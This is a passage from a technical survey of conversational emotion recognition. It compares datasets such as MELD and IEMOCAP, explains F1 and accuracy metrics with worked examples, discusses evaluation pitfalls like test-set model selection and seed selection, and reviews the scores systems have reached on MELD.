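The majority rule also removes some turns whose emotion is fairly obvious. In the engagement scene, the woman says, "He proposed," and laughs. One annotator chose excitement, one chose happiness and one chose both. The two emotions tied at two votes each, so the turn has no gold label, even though both evaluators who rated valence gave it 5. The four-label version does not restore the turn, because researchers merge the two emotions only after the vote. By the same rule, four of the eleven turns that Busso and colleagues print from this scene have no gold label.

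EmoryNLP keeps the 24% of utterances on which its four workers split two against two or all chose different labels. Zahiri and Choi gave each of these the label chosen by the worker who had most closely matched the majority on other utterances. M3ED's annotators reviewed dialogues with poor agreement, and the 0.5% of utterances still unresolved went to other annotators. The M3ED paper reports a kappa of 0.59 and compares it favourably with MELD's 0.43, but the 0.59 appears to have been calculated after the revisions, which would have raised it.

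### The datasets compared

| Dataset | Speakers and speech | What annotators saw | Labels | Neutral | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | Sitcom characters, scripted | Video clips | Seven emotions, including neutral | 47% | 11 dialogues with unresolved lines |
| IEMOCAP | Ten actors in pairs, scripted and improvised | Video and earlier turns | Nine emotions and "other"; three 1–5 scales | 23%; 31% with four labels | 26% of turns with six labels, 45% with four |
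| SEMAINE | 20 users and an operator in character, unscripted | Video recordings | Five continuous traces, optional descriptions | No such label | Changes within an utterance, if averaged |
| EmoryNLP | Sitcom characters, scripted | Transcript only | Six emotions from the feeling wheel, plus neutral | 30% | Nothing; a tie-break settles disputes |
| DailyDialog | Two-person dialogues written for learners | Text only | Six emotions and "other" | 83% "other" | Dialogues with more than two speakers |
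| M3ED | Characters in 56 Mandarin series, scripted | Video and earlier lines | Same seven as MELD, blends allowed | 41% | Nothing after labelling |

These tasks are all called emotion recognition, but they test different things. On DailyDialog, a system mostly has to decide whether a written line expresses one of six emotions and, if so, whether that emotion is anything but happiness. On the four-label version of IEMOCAP, it has to sort acted turns into broad groups, after researchers have removed many of the doubtful cases. On SEMAINE, it has to estimate how positive or active someone seems. On EmoryNLP, it has to predict what people would infer from a script, so a system that also used the actors' voices could lose points for detecting something the annotators never heard.

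A high score on one dataset therefore doesn't imply a high score on another, and the average across several datasets has no clear meaning. A system that does well on many of them has at least shown that it can adapt to different labels and material.

### Two sets of labels for *Friends*

MELD and EmoryNLP can be compared more directly because they share some dialogues. *FETA* (Albalak, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) puts the overlap at 22.2%. In the shared scenes, a character's words have one gold label from people who read them and another from people who watched the clip.

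Five of the seven labels in MELD have close equivalents in EmoryNLP: joy and joyful, anger and mad, fear and scared, sadness and sad, and neutral in both. The remaining labels, surprise and disgust in MELD and peaceful and powerful in EmoryNLP, have no close equivalents.

In one EmoryNLP scene, Joey interrupts a conversation with "Oh my god," then explains, "I suddenly had the feeling that I was falling. But I'm not." All four workers labelled the explanation scared. For "Oh my god," two chose scared, one sad and one joyful. Surprise would be a natural choice, but it is on MELD's list and not EmoryNLP's. MELD's list, in turn, has no equivalent of peaceful, the EmoryNLP label for "What a coincidence, I listen in my sleep." An annotator using MELD's list would probably have to label that line neutral or joy.

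A system could therefore interpret a line the same way in both datasets and still need to give a different label in each. Different label lists are only one possible reason why a shared line might have different labels. EmoryNLP's annotators were crowd workers who had a transcript, while MELD's were three students who had the video. The choice of annotators or the material they were given could also have changed the label.

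The two datasets, which label dialogue from the same show, have something in common that a system can learn. In *An Exploration of Data Efficiency in Intra-Dataset Task Transfer for Dialog Understanding*, Ross, Yoffe and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT on EmoryNLP before training it on MELD. This raised its average F1 on MELD from 0.48 to 0.53 when they used a fifth of the MELD training data, and from 0.54 to 0.56 when they used all of it. A second model, T5, gained almost nothing in either case.

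## How predictions are scored

Two papers can report "average F1" scores that differ by 20 points for the same MELD predictions, depending on whether the average gives equal weight to every utterance or to every emotion. The gap can be this large because nearly half of the test set is neutral.

### The metrics

The usual metrics start from three counts for each emotion $c$. True positives ($TP_c$) are utterances with the gold label $c$ that the system also labels $c$. False positives ($FP_c$) are utterances with a different gold label that the system labels $c$. False negatives ($FN_c$) are utterances with the gold label $c$ that the system labels differently.

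Precision is the share of the system's $c$ answers that are right:

$$P_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c}$$

Recall is the share of gold $c$ utterances that the system finds:

$$R_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FN_c}$$

F1 combines the two and stays close to the lower one:

$$F1_c = 2 \times \frac{P_c \times R_c}{P_c + R_c}$$

Suppose 50 test utterances have the gold label fear, and a system labels 40 utterances fear, 20 of them correctly. Its precision is 50% (20 of 40), its recall is 40% (20 of 50) and its F1 is 44.4%. If a system never labels an utterance fear, its precision for fear is undefined, and researchers normally set the F1 to zero.

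To get one number for the whole test set, researchers combine the emotions in one of four ways. Here $N$ is the number of test utterances, $C$ the number of emotions and $n_c$ the number of utterances with the gold label $c$:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\sum_c TP_c}{N} \qquad \text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c R_c$$

$$\text{Weighted F1} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\, F1_c \qquad \text{Macro F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c F1_c$$

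Accuracy and weighted F1 weight each emotion by how common it is, while balanced accuracy and macro F1 weight all emotions equally, so the 50 fear utterances in MELD's test set count as much as the 1,256 neutral ones. *SCoPE* (Kaplan and Wermter, 2026) reports that researchers most often use accuracy and weighted F1 for MELD and IEMOCAP.

Speech researchers often call balanced accuracy "unweighted average recall" or "unweighted accuracy", and call ordinary accuracy "weighted accuracy". The names are confusing but correct, because ordinary accuracy is also an average of the recall for each emotion, weighted by how often that emotion occurs.

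### Always answering neutral

A system that always answers "neutral" is right on 1,256 of MELD's 2,610 test utterances, an accuracy of 48.1%. For neutral, its precision is 48.1% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.481 / 1.481, or 65.0%. Its F1 for each of the other six emotions is zero. Its weighted F1 is therefore 0.481 × 65.0 = 31.3%, its macro F1 is 65.0 / 7 = 9.3%, and its balanced accuracy is 100 / 7 = 14.3%.

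Real systems can score below this on one metric and far above it on another. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, tested three omni models zero-shot on MELD and published all four metrics. Two of the models appear here:

| System | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 48.1 | 31.3 | 9.3 | 14.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, text only | 43.1 | 43.4 | 36.7 | 42.7 |
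| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, text only | 61.9 | 60.2 | 46.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, text and audio | 63.2 | 61.1 | 46.0 | 42.4 |

MiniCPM's accuracy is five points lower than that of a system that labels every line neutral, but its balanced accuracy is three times as high. It distinguishes the emotions to some extent but misses many neutral lines, which lowers its accuracy substantially because neutral is so common.

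The two Qwen rows show a smaller conflict. Adding audio raised accuracy by 1.3 points but lowered balanced accuracy by 1.6. The model got better at recognizing joy, but its average recall for anger, disgust, fear and sadness fell by about five points. Someone who wanted to detect distress would probably prefer the version without audio, even though its accuracy and weighted F1 are lower.

### The DialogueRNN baseline

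The best baseline in MELD's own paper was DialogueRNN, a neural network that tracks each speaker's state through the conversation. Using text and audio, it had a weighted F1 of 60.25. Poria and colleagues also published its F1 for each emotion, so its other averages are easy to work out:

| Emotion | Test utterances | F1 | Points added to weighted F1 | Points added to macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
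| Neutral | 1,256 | 77.44 | 37.27 | 11.06 |
| Joy | 402 | 54.40 | 8.38 | 7.77 |
| Anger | 345 | 43.65 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| Surprise | 281 | 52.51 | 5.65 | 7.50 |
| Sadness | 208 | 34.59 | 2.76 | 4.94 |
| Disgust | 68 | 7.89 | 0.21 | 1.13 |
| Fear | 50 | 11.68 | 0.22 | 1.67 |
| All | 2,610 | | 60.25 | 40.31 |

The neutral class accounts for 62% of DialogueRNN's weighted F1. Fear and disgust together account for less than half a point, so the model would still score 59.8 if it never recognized either emotion. Its macro F1 would fall from 40.3 to 37.5.

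Which system scores higher can also depend on the metric. Poria and colleagues compared DialogueRNN with bcLSTM, an older network that does not keep track of who is speaking. DialogueRNN leads on weighted F1 (60.25 to 59.25), but bcLSTM is level or very slightly ahead on macro F1 (40.42 to 40.31), mainly because its F1 for disgust is three times as high.

Readers can use the same arithmetic to check published tables, because the number of test utterances for each emotion is public. In Kaplan and Wermter's comparison of MELD results, GS-MCC has the highest weighted F1, 69.0, but its seven F1 scores average only 67.2 when weighted by utterance count. For another system, CFN-ESA, the same average is 66.36, which matches the number listed as its accuracy, so its accuracy and weighted F1 have probably been swapped.

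Zhu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, report a system called EMART's scores for each emotion. The weighted average of these scores is 66.2, but the table gives 64.7. Several of the scores exactly match possible recall values. For example, the score for joy is 60.45, which is 243 out of 402. If the scores are recalls, the "macro F1" in the same row is a balanced accuracy. Discrepancies of one or two points are as large as many reported improvements.

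### How much of a score is chance

MELD's test set is a sample of *Friends* dialogue, and a different sample would give a different score. For an accuracy of $p$ on $N$ independent utterances, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The 95% margin of sampling error is 1.8 points either way for a system with 65% accuracy on 2,610 utterances. The margin can be much wider for a single emotion. If a system finds 20 of the 50 fear utterances, its recall is 40%, with a margin of about 14 points. Sampling error in fear recall alone can move balanced accuracy by two points.

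When two systems label the same utterances, a paired comparison is more precise because difficult utterances are difficult for both. Only the utterances that exactly one system gets right affect the difference in their scores. When Kim and colleagues gave Qwen the audio, it corrected 169 of its text-only errors and got 135 previously correct answers wrong. The net gain is 34 utterances out of 2,606, or 1.3 percentage points. Their 95% interval runs from −0.1 to +2.7, so the audio may not have helped.

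The 95% margin of error for the difference between two systems' scores is roughly $1.96\sqrt{d/N}$, where $N$ is the number of test utterances and $d$ is the share of them that only one of the two systems gets right. On MELD, the margin is 1.2 points if $d$ is 10% and 1.7 points if $d$ is 20%.

Many claimed advances are small. In *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Dutta, Balaji and Ganapathy (2026) report a new best weighted F1 of 69.5 on MELD, 2.3 points above the best rival in their table. Part of that lead came from newer language and speech models, which turn words and sound into numerical features. When Dutta and colleagues gave the same features to three older systems, the best reached 68.4, which cut the lead to 1.1 points.

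Zhu and colleagues' table has five systems with weighted F1 between 70.07 and 70.66, too close to rank reliably from the scores alone. Their own system, CLEAR, is the lowest of the five, but they point out that it has the highest macro F1 among the systems with complete results. It scores 57.5, and the next system, Causal-ERC, scores 56.9. This lead depends on fear, which has only 50 utterances and where CLEAR's F1 is almost eight points higher. Across the other six emotions, Causal-ERC averages 61.1 and CLEAR 60.4.

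### Resampling by dialogue

The formulas above treat utterances as independent. But utterances in one dialogue share speakers, topic and background noise, and a system that misunderstands the situation may get several of them wrong together. The real margin of error may therefore be wider than the formulas give.

Kim and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole dialogues, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap. For MELD, the procedure is as follows:

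1. Draw 280 dialogues at random from the 280 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score, or the difference between two systems, on the utterances in the drawn dialogues.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The same procedure works for macro F1 and other metrics that have no simple formula for the margin.

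Resampling by dialogue, rather than treating utterances as independent, seems to make little difference on MELD. It widens the margin of error on Qwen's 1.3-point gain from about 1.3 points to about 1.4. The effect is larger on IEMOCAP, where dialogues average 49 utterances, compared with nine on MELD. There, the omni model Baichuan-Omni-1.5 gained 4.2 points from audio, and resampling by dialogue widens the margin from about 1.2 points to about 2.0.

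### Several training runs

Training a neural network also involves chance. The network starts from random values and processes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing only the seed changes the score.

Jeong and Nyamathi (2026), in *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation*, trained each of their models with ten seeds. On MELD, the standard deviation of weighted F1 was between 0.5 and 0.75 points. They complain that many reported improvements come from a single run, so readers cannot tell whether a better design or a lucky seed produced the gain.

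Scores for rare emotions vary far more between training runs than the overall score does. Zhu and colleagues retrained CMERC, a 2024 system, with five seeds. Its weighted F1 was 65.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its F1 for fear was 19.9 with a standard deviation of 7.6.

A researcher who trains a model ten times and reports the best run gets a higher score without improving the model. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With the spread that Jeong and Nyamathi found, this adds about one point. Kaplan and Wermter report both the mean and the best of ten runs for their system SCoPE. On IEMOCAP, its mean weighted F1 is 74.7 and its best is 75.8. The strongest competing system in their table scores 73.9, so reporting the best run instead of the mean increases SCoPE's lead from 0.8 to 1.9 points.

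Running several seeds shows how much the score depends on training, with the test utterances fixed. This does not replace resampling the test set, because a score that varies little across seeds can still vary widely across samples of test utterances. The bootstrap estimates that second source of variation by resampling the utterances while keeping the trained model fixed.

The answers of zero-shot models can vary too. *Bias in Emotion Recognition with ChatGPT* describes an experiment in which researchers ran ChatGPT twice on MELD's test data. *Bias in Emotion Recognition with ChatGPT* (2023) gives a kappa of 0.65 between the two runs. If ChatGPT used the labels about as often as MELD's annotators did, roughly a quarter of its answers changed. Testers can avoid most of this by setting the model to choose its most probable answer every time, as Kim and colleagues did for two of their three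 models. (The third used a different method that also involves no random choice.)

### Which utterances the system may read

The standard definition of the task lets a system use later utterances to label the emotion in an earlier one. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Pseudo Future Contexts for Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, point out that some systems rely heavily on later utterances, which are not always available in real use. Later utterances can help a lot. If someone replies "Why are you shouting at me?", the previous line was probably angry. *Disentangled Variational Autoencoder for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2023) found that past and future context together beat past context alone at every window size tested.

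A system that uses later utterances has an easier task than one that labels each utterance as it arrives, but the two kinds often appear in the same ranking. Jeong and Nyamathi mark which systems in their tables use later utterances and warn readers not to treat the tables as a strict comparison. Zhu and colleagues give CLEAR at most ten earlier utterances and no later ones, but their tables don't mark which of the other systems use later utterances.

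### Which labels and utterances count

Leaving out rare emotions raises the average even if the system gets no better. Poria and colleagues retrained DialogueRNN on MELD without fear and disgust, and its weighted F1 rose from 60.25 to 61.6. They describe this as an improvement, but the score rose only because it no longer counted the two hardest emotions. The seven-emotion version already averaged 62.7 on the other five, so the retrained system was slightly worse on them, mostly because its F1 for sadness dropped from 34.6 to 20.3.

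Scores on IEMOCAP also depend on which emotion labels are included. The reproducibility study *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (2023) retrained a published model without the utterances labelled happy, as the original paper had done, and got almost the same score. When it included those utterances, the score fell considerably.

A table may omit a system's scores for some emotions even when those emotions were among the system's labels. Kaplan and Wermter's table gives no fear or disgust scores for the systems JOYFUL and PCDS, but the two systems' overall scores are consistent with an average over all seven emotions. The missing fear and disgust F1 scores would then average about 9 for JOYFUL and 14 for PCDS.

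Filtering the test set, as in Wang and Beigi's cleaned version of MELD, causes a similar problem. Most researchers also test only on utterances where a majority of annotators chose the same label. Chou argues in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024) that they should keep every utterance and every rating. A deployed system cannot skip the utterances that people disagree about, so a score that leaves them out is probably too high.

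### Choosing a model on the test data

Researchers should use separate validation data to make development choices, such as how large the network should be and when to stop training. If they choose whatever scores best on the test set, the result partly reflects how well the choices fit those particular utterances.

Unlike MELD, IEMOCAP has no development set for selecting models, and Dutta and colleagues write that earlier researchers often selected theirs directly on the test set. The practice continues in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations via Class-Wise Adaptive Modality Fusion* (2026), which follows an earlier protocol that uses Session 5 of IEMOCAP, the recordings of the fifth pair of actors, as both validation and test data. The test score therefore determines when training stops.

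*Speech Emotion Recognition with Global-Aware Fusion on Multi-scale Feature Representation* (2022) shows how the practice of evaluating without a validation set persists. The paper includes an apology for not having one and explains that it was left out to match earlier work. Results with a validation set were added after reviewers objected.

Selecting models on test data and letting the same speakers appear in training and testing can inflate scores substantially. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) reran two published methods whose original papers had done both on CREMA-D, a collection of short acted clips. With both faults corrected, one score fell from 77.5 to 67.3 and the other from 76.6 to 65.9. Because both were corrected together, the results do not show how much each fault contributed. CREMA-D also has no conversations, so the size of the drop may not carry over to MELD or IEMOCAP.

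### Different splits of IEMOCAP

Even researchers who keep validation and test data apart divide IEMOCAP differently. Dutta and colleagues train on Sessions 2 to 4, validate on Session 1 and test on Session 5. *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2023) also tests on Session 5 but takes 10% of the training data for validation, which leaves more for training. Kim and colleagues did no training, so they could test on all five sessions. Their scores cover 7,380 utterances, compared with 1,622 for Zhu and colleagues.

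A Session 5 test has only 31 dialogues and two actors. A system that happens to suit those two voices will look better than it is, and running more seeds or resampling the dialogues can't reveal this. Testing on each session in turn reduces the risk.

The way a dataset is split into training and test data can change which model design appears best. *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024) split IEMOCAP at random, by speaker, and by both speaker and script, and found that the best size for the language model BERT depended on the split. Larger models are more likely to memorize their training material, but this was visible only when the test speakers and scripts were new.

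### Answers the tester cannot read

A trained classifier always outputs one of the permitted labels, but a language model may give a label that isn't on the list, such as "annoyed", describe two emotions without choosing one, or run out of memory before it answers. The tester can drop these cases or count them as wrong.

Dropping failed answers makes $N$ smaller and can inflate the score of a model that fails mainly on difficult utterances. Counting them as wrong measures what a user would get. Under that rule, a failed answer to an angry line lowers recall for anger but does not lower precision for any emotion.

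Failures were rare in Kim and colleagues' tests on MELD, at most 15 of 2,610 utterances in any condition of their main experiment. On IEMOCAP, MiniCPM failed on up to 110 of 7,380 utterances, enough to affect one conclusion. MiniCPM seemed to do better with audio and video from an unrelated scene than with text alone, and the gain of 1.6 points was statistically significant when the researchers dropped failures. When they counted failures as wrong, the gain shrank to 1.0 point and was no longer significant.

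### What a complete report contains

A reader can interpret and compare a result if the researchers provide the following:

- Accuracy, weighted F1 and macro F1, with precision, recall and the number of test utterances for each emotion. The always-neutral scores are a helpful reference point.
- The version of the dataset, the list of labels, and the number of utterances they removed and why.
- The modalities and the number of earlier and later utterances that the system receives. For a language model, this includes the exact model version and prompt.
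- The division into training, validation and test data, and which part they used to choose settings and to stop training.
- The mean and standard deviation over several seeds, with any best run clearly marked as such.
- A confidence interval from resampling dialogues, both for the score and for its difference from the main rival on the same utterances.
- The number of unreadable or missing answers, with these counted as wrong in the main score.
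- The system's answer to every test utterance, which Kim and colleagues released for their models. From these, other researchers can calculate any metric they prefer and compare two systems line by line.

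## The systems tested on MELD and the scores they reach

Weighted F1 on MELD has risen from about 60 when the dataset appeared to about 70 in 2026. Researchers tried many ways of representing a conversation, but most of the gain came from better language models.

### A memory for each speaker

DialogueRNN keeps a separate memory for each person in a scene. Each memory is a vector (a list of numbers). A small network called a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, updates it by mixing the old vector with new information. The utterance itself also enters as a vector, $u_t$. When speaker $s$ says something, the system takes four steps:

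1. It updates a memory of the whole scene from the utterance and the speaker's memory so far: $g_t = \text{GRU}_G(g_{t-1}, [u_t; q_{s,t-1}])$.
2. It compares the utterance with the scene memory at each earlier point and averages those memories, giving the most relevant ones more weight. The result is a context vector, $c_t$.
3. It updates the speaker's memory: $q_{s,t} = \text{GRU}_P(q_{s,t-1}, [u_t; c_t])$. In the basic version, the other speakers' memories stay as they were.
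4. It updates an emotion vector, $e_t = \text{GRU}_E(e_{t-1}, q_{s,t})$, and a final layer turns this into a probability for each of the seven labels.

When Chandler says "No, don't. I beg of you!" in the job interview scene, the model's memory for him reflects his earlier lines "I see" and "Good to know." The context vector can also include information from the interviewer's offer to go into detail. The memories reset for each dialogue, so nothing carries over from one of Chandler's scenes to the next.

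SCoPE, from 2026, turns the memory into an explicit forecast. Before SCoPE processes an utterance, a GRU takes the probabilities from the previous utterance and the identity of the new speaker, and scores how likely each emotion is to come next. Another network scores the emotions from the utterance's words, voice and picture. A third component estimates the probability $p_{\text{shift}}$ that the speaker's emotion has changed. Kaplan and Wermter then combine the scores:

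$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{evidence}} + \beta\,(1 - p_{\text{shift}})\, z_{\text{forecast}}$$

Kaplan and Wermter set $\beta$ to 1 for MELD, so if a change of emotion is 90% likely, the forecast counts for a tenth of its full weight. The average weighted F1 over ten runs was 65.7, compared with 63.4 for the network they started from. About four-fifths of this gain came from the neutral class, where F1 rose from 75.1 to 79.5. Kaplan and Wermter instead emphasize the benefit for rare emotions, and F1 for fear rose from 22.1 to 26.0.

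### Links between utterances

Graph models drop the running memory. DialogueGCN (2019) treats each utterance as a point in a network and links it to the utterances around it. The type of link depends on who is speaking and which utterance came first. Each point updates its vector from those of its neighbours, so a reply's vector can include information directly from a question asked several utterances earlier. Links also run backwards, so information from later utterances can reach earlier ones, whereas DAG-ERC (2021) allows only forward links.

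The extra structure by itself did little to raise scores. *Do LLMs Feel?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists DialogueRNN at 57.0, DialogueGCN at 58.1 and DAG-ERC at 63.6. The DialogueRNN score is probably for its text-only version, since the version with text and audio scored 60.3.

### Language models trained on the dialogue

InstructERC (2023) gives a large language model the text of a dialogue and instructs it to name the emotion of one line, and the model writes the label as a word. Researchers usually fine-tune such models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. InstructERC reached 69.2 on MELD.

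Li and colleagues' own system, PRC-Emo, follows the same approach with more help in the prompt:

1. A language model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B, describes the emotion that the speaker shows and the emotion that the speaker may be hiding. It also writes a description of about 100 words of the speaker's character.
2. A search finds the three most similar lines, with their labels, in a collection of 36,712 labelled utterances.
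3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, receives the recent dialogue, the descriptions, the three examples and the list of permitted labels, and outputs one label.

During training, the smaller model starts with dialogues in which emotions change little and moves on to harder ones. PRC-Emo scores 70.4. Plain LoRA fine-tuning of the same model scores 68.7, so the additions together raise the score by 1.7 points. Qwen3-14B writes the description of the speaker from the entire dialogue, including lines after the one to be labelled, so the system has information it would not have in a live conversation.

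### Combining words, voice and picture

MiSTER-E, the 2026 system by Dutta and colleagues, uses one language model for the words and another for the speech. Both are fine-tuned on MELD's labels, and a further network adds information from earlier and later utterances. Three classifiers then score the emotions, one from the words, one from the speech and one from both. A small network sets each classifier's weight for each utterance.

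The weighted total can favour an emotion that no single classifier ranked first. Suppose the text classifier gives anger 2.0 and sadness 1.8, the speech classifier gives neutral 2.0 and sadness 1.8, and all other scores are zero. With equal weights, sadness averages 1.8, while anger and neutral each average 1.0. Dutta and colleagues show a MELD line where this happened and sadness was the gold label. A version that used one combined classifier for all the inputs scored 67.9 instead of 69.5.

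CLEAR starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes in text and images. Zhu and colleagues give it the line, the earlier dialogue, four images of the speaker's face and an audio model's written description of the voice. They fine-tune it to name the emotion, then train a separate classifier on its internal state just before it answers, a vector of 4,096 numbers. They use the classifier's answer instead of the model's own because they think the internal state may contain information about emotion that is lost when the model picks a word.

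Because a short line such as "Fine." could get lost among so much context, CLEAR also computes separate vectors for the line's words and sound, and a small network sets how far to move the main vector towards them for each utterance. This adds 1.5 points to macro F1. Fine-tuning matters much more. A classifier on the internal state of the original Qwen model was right on 60.0% of MELD's test lines, compared with 69.8% for the same classifier on the fine-tuned model.

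### Models without training on MELD

General-purpose models score lower without training on MELD. In Kim and colleagues' zero-shot tests, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 61.1, close to DialogueRNN's score.

In *When to Call an LLM*, Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with an inexpensive classifier they trained on MELD. They work for Five9, which sells contact-centre software, and wanted to know when a language model is worth its cost. With six labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 63.1 and the classifier 56.1. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o-mini used the neutral label too rarely and scored below the classifier. The open model Llama-3-8B scored below the classifier with every prompt.

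On the 118 fear and disgust lines, the reported F1 is 53.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.3 for the classifier. The 53.3 is higher than CLEAR's results for these emotions, but it seems to leave out lines with other gold labels, and therefore most false alarms. If so, GPT-4o-mini would have found a little over a third of the fear and disgust lines.

*UEmo-D1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the newer models Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-Omni on a collection of emotion tasks that includes 500 MELD clips. None of the four was its developer's strongest model at the time. Their average accuracy on ten conversational tests ranged from 67.8% for Gemini and GPT to 71.7% for Qwen3-Omni. These averages are weak evidence of how well the models do on MELD, because seven of the ten tests come from CMU-MOSEI, the collection of YouTube monologues, and six of those seven offer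 only two possible answers.

### Scores since 2018

The table lists systems that their developers trained on MELD. The DialogueRNN scores come from the MELD paper. Li and colleagues report the scores for DialogueGCN, COSMIC, DAG-ERC, InstructERC, BiosERC and PRC-Emo, and Zhu and colleagues report those for M2FNet, DialogueLLM, DialogueMMT and CLEAR. For DialogueRNN, SCoPE and MiSTER-E, the macro F1 is the average of each system's published scores for the individual emotions.

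| Year | System | Main design | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | DialogueRNN | Speaker memories | 60.25 | 40.3 |
| 2019 | DialogueGCN | Graph | 58.10 | – |
| 2020 | COSMIC | Speaker memories and common-sense knowledge | 65.21 | – |
| 2021 | DAG-ERC | Graph | 63.63 | – |
| 2022 | M2FNet | Fusion | 66.71 | 47.88 |
| 2023 | InstructERC | Fine-tuned language model | 69.15 | – |
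| 2024 | BiosERC | Fine-tuned language model | 69.83 | – |
| 2025 | DialogueLLM | Fine-tuned language model | 71.90 | – |
| 2025 | DialogueMMT | Fine-tuned multimodal model | 70.66 | 56.68 |
| 2026 | SCoPE | Fusion with an emotion forecast | 65.65 | 50.2 |
| 2026 | MiSTER-E | Fusion of language-model features | 69.5 | 56.4 |
| 2026 | PRC-Emo | Fine-tuned language model | 70.44 | – |
| 2026 | CLEAR | Fusion around a fine-tuned multimodal model | 70.07 | 57.46 |

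Differences of about a point in this table mean little, because of sampling error and because researchers sometimes miscopy scores. For the graph model DER-GCN, Kaplan and Wermter list a weighted F1 of 66.1 and Zhu and colleagues list 65.5. Both papers give the same scores for the individual emotions, and those scores average 65.5. Li and colleagues describe PRC-Emo's 70.4 as the best result so far, but their comparison leaves out DialogueLLM and DialogueMMT.

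Scores on MELD have made two large jumps, one around 2020, when researchers began to represent the words with pretrained language models such as RoBERTa, and one in 2023, with fine-tuned large language models. Since then, the best score has risen by less than three points.

Two experiments suggest that the language models account for most of this progress. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on RoBERTa's representation of the target line alone, and it scored 65.3. They also retrained four systems dating from 2024 to 2026 that are more elaborate and use the conversation as well, and these scored between 65.5 and 65.6. Dutta and colleagues gave MiSTER-E's features to three older systems, which gained 1.6 to 2.9 points. MiSTER-E scored 66.4 with older features, 3.1 points below its full score.

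The scores for individual emotions improved unevenly. CMERC, in the middle column below, is one of the four systems that Zhu and colleagues retrained.

| Emotion | DialogueRNN (2018) | CMERC (2024) | CLEAR (2026) | Points added to weighted F1, 2018 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77.4 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 2.2 |
| Joy | 54.4 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 1.9 |
| Anger | 43.7 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 2.4 |
| Surprise | 52.5 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 0.7 |
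| Sadness | 34.6 | 40.5 | 50.1 | 1.2 |
| Disgust | 7.9 | 21.9 | 43.4 | 0.9 |
| Fear | 11.7 | 19.9 | 39.6 | 0.5 |

Scores for disgust and fear improved most, by 36 and 28 points, but together these gains added only about 1.5 points to weighted F1. Over the same period, macro F1 rose by 17 points and weighted F1 by 10, so weighted F1, the score usually reported, understates the progress on rare emotions. Much of that progress is recent. In Zhu and colleagues' table, F1 for fear is between 3 and 21 for older kinds of system and between 32 and 40 for those built on large language models.

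Even CLEAR's 39.6 for fear is low. A system with about that score might find 20 of the 50 fear lines and wrongly label 30 other lines as fear. CLEAR also barely improved on surprise, where three other recent systems score 63 or 64.

### The habits of six characters

Because the same six characters speak most of MELD's lines, a system could raise its score by learning how each tends to behave. For example, if annotators usually labeled Chandler's dry remarks neutral, a system that recognized Chandler could predict neutral more readily for him than for Ross.

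One component of SCoPE could learn such habits because its forecast depends on who is speaking. But Kaplan and Wermter did not test a version without the speaker's identity, so the gain may come mostly from knowing the previous emotion. Li and colleagues ran a more specific test on PRC-Emo. When they removed the description of the speaker's character from an already reduced prompt, the score fell by only 0.3 points.

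MiSTER-E scores 69.5 without receiving speaker names, so a system doesn't need to be told who is speaking to do well. It could still have learned the main characters' habits, because it receives the audio and may recognize the characters by voice, as Carneiro and colleagues' model usually did. Wang and Beigi built their system on features for recognizing speakers and faces. It scored 64.3 on their filtered version of MELD, but this does not show how much the characters' habits helped.

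A better test would train one system with Monica's lines and another without them, then compare their results on her. Character descriptions have a small measured effect, but no experiment described here separates a system's general ability to recognize emotion from what it has learned about these six characters.

### *Friends* in the training data

Large language models may also have been trained on the show's widely available scripts during their original training. Li and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen3-8B because it scored 0.7 points higher than the older Qwen2.5-7B on MELD but 1.1 points lower on IEMOCAP. They suggest that Qwen3 may instead be better at complex dialogue. The difference on MELD is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

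The evidence that models remember popular films is stronger. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, wrote multiple-choice questions about 61 films that are probably in the public domain. Given only each film's title and year, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 answered between 38.8% and 40.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of that margin may come from ruling out implausible answers rather than from memory. Bamman and colleagues treated it as memorization and removed questions until accuracy without the film was close to 25%.

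This is indirect evidence about MELD. *Friends* is probably discussed online far more than most of those films, so models may remember it better. But a model could remember that Chandler hated a job interview without knowing which of seven emotion labels the three student annotators chose for one of his lines. Knowledge of the plot would help most where the clip and the nearby dialogue leave the emotion unclear, while memorized labels would help on every line.

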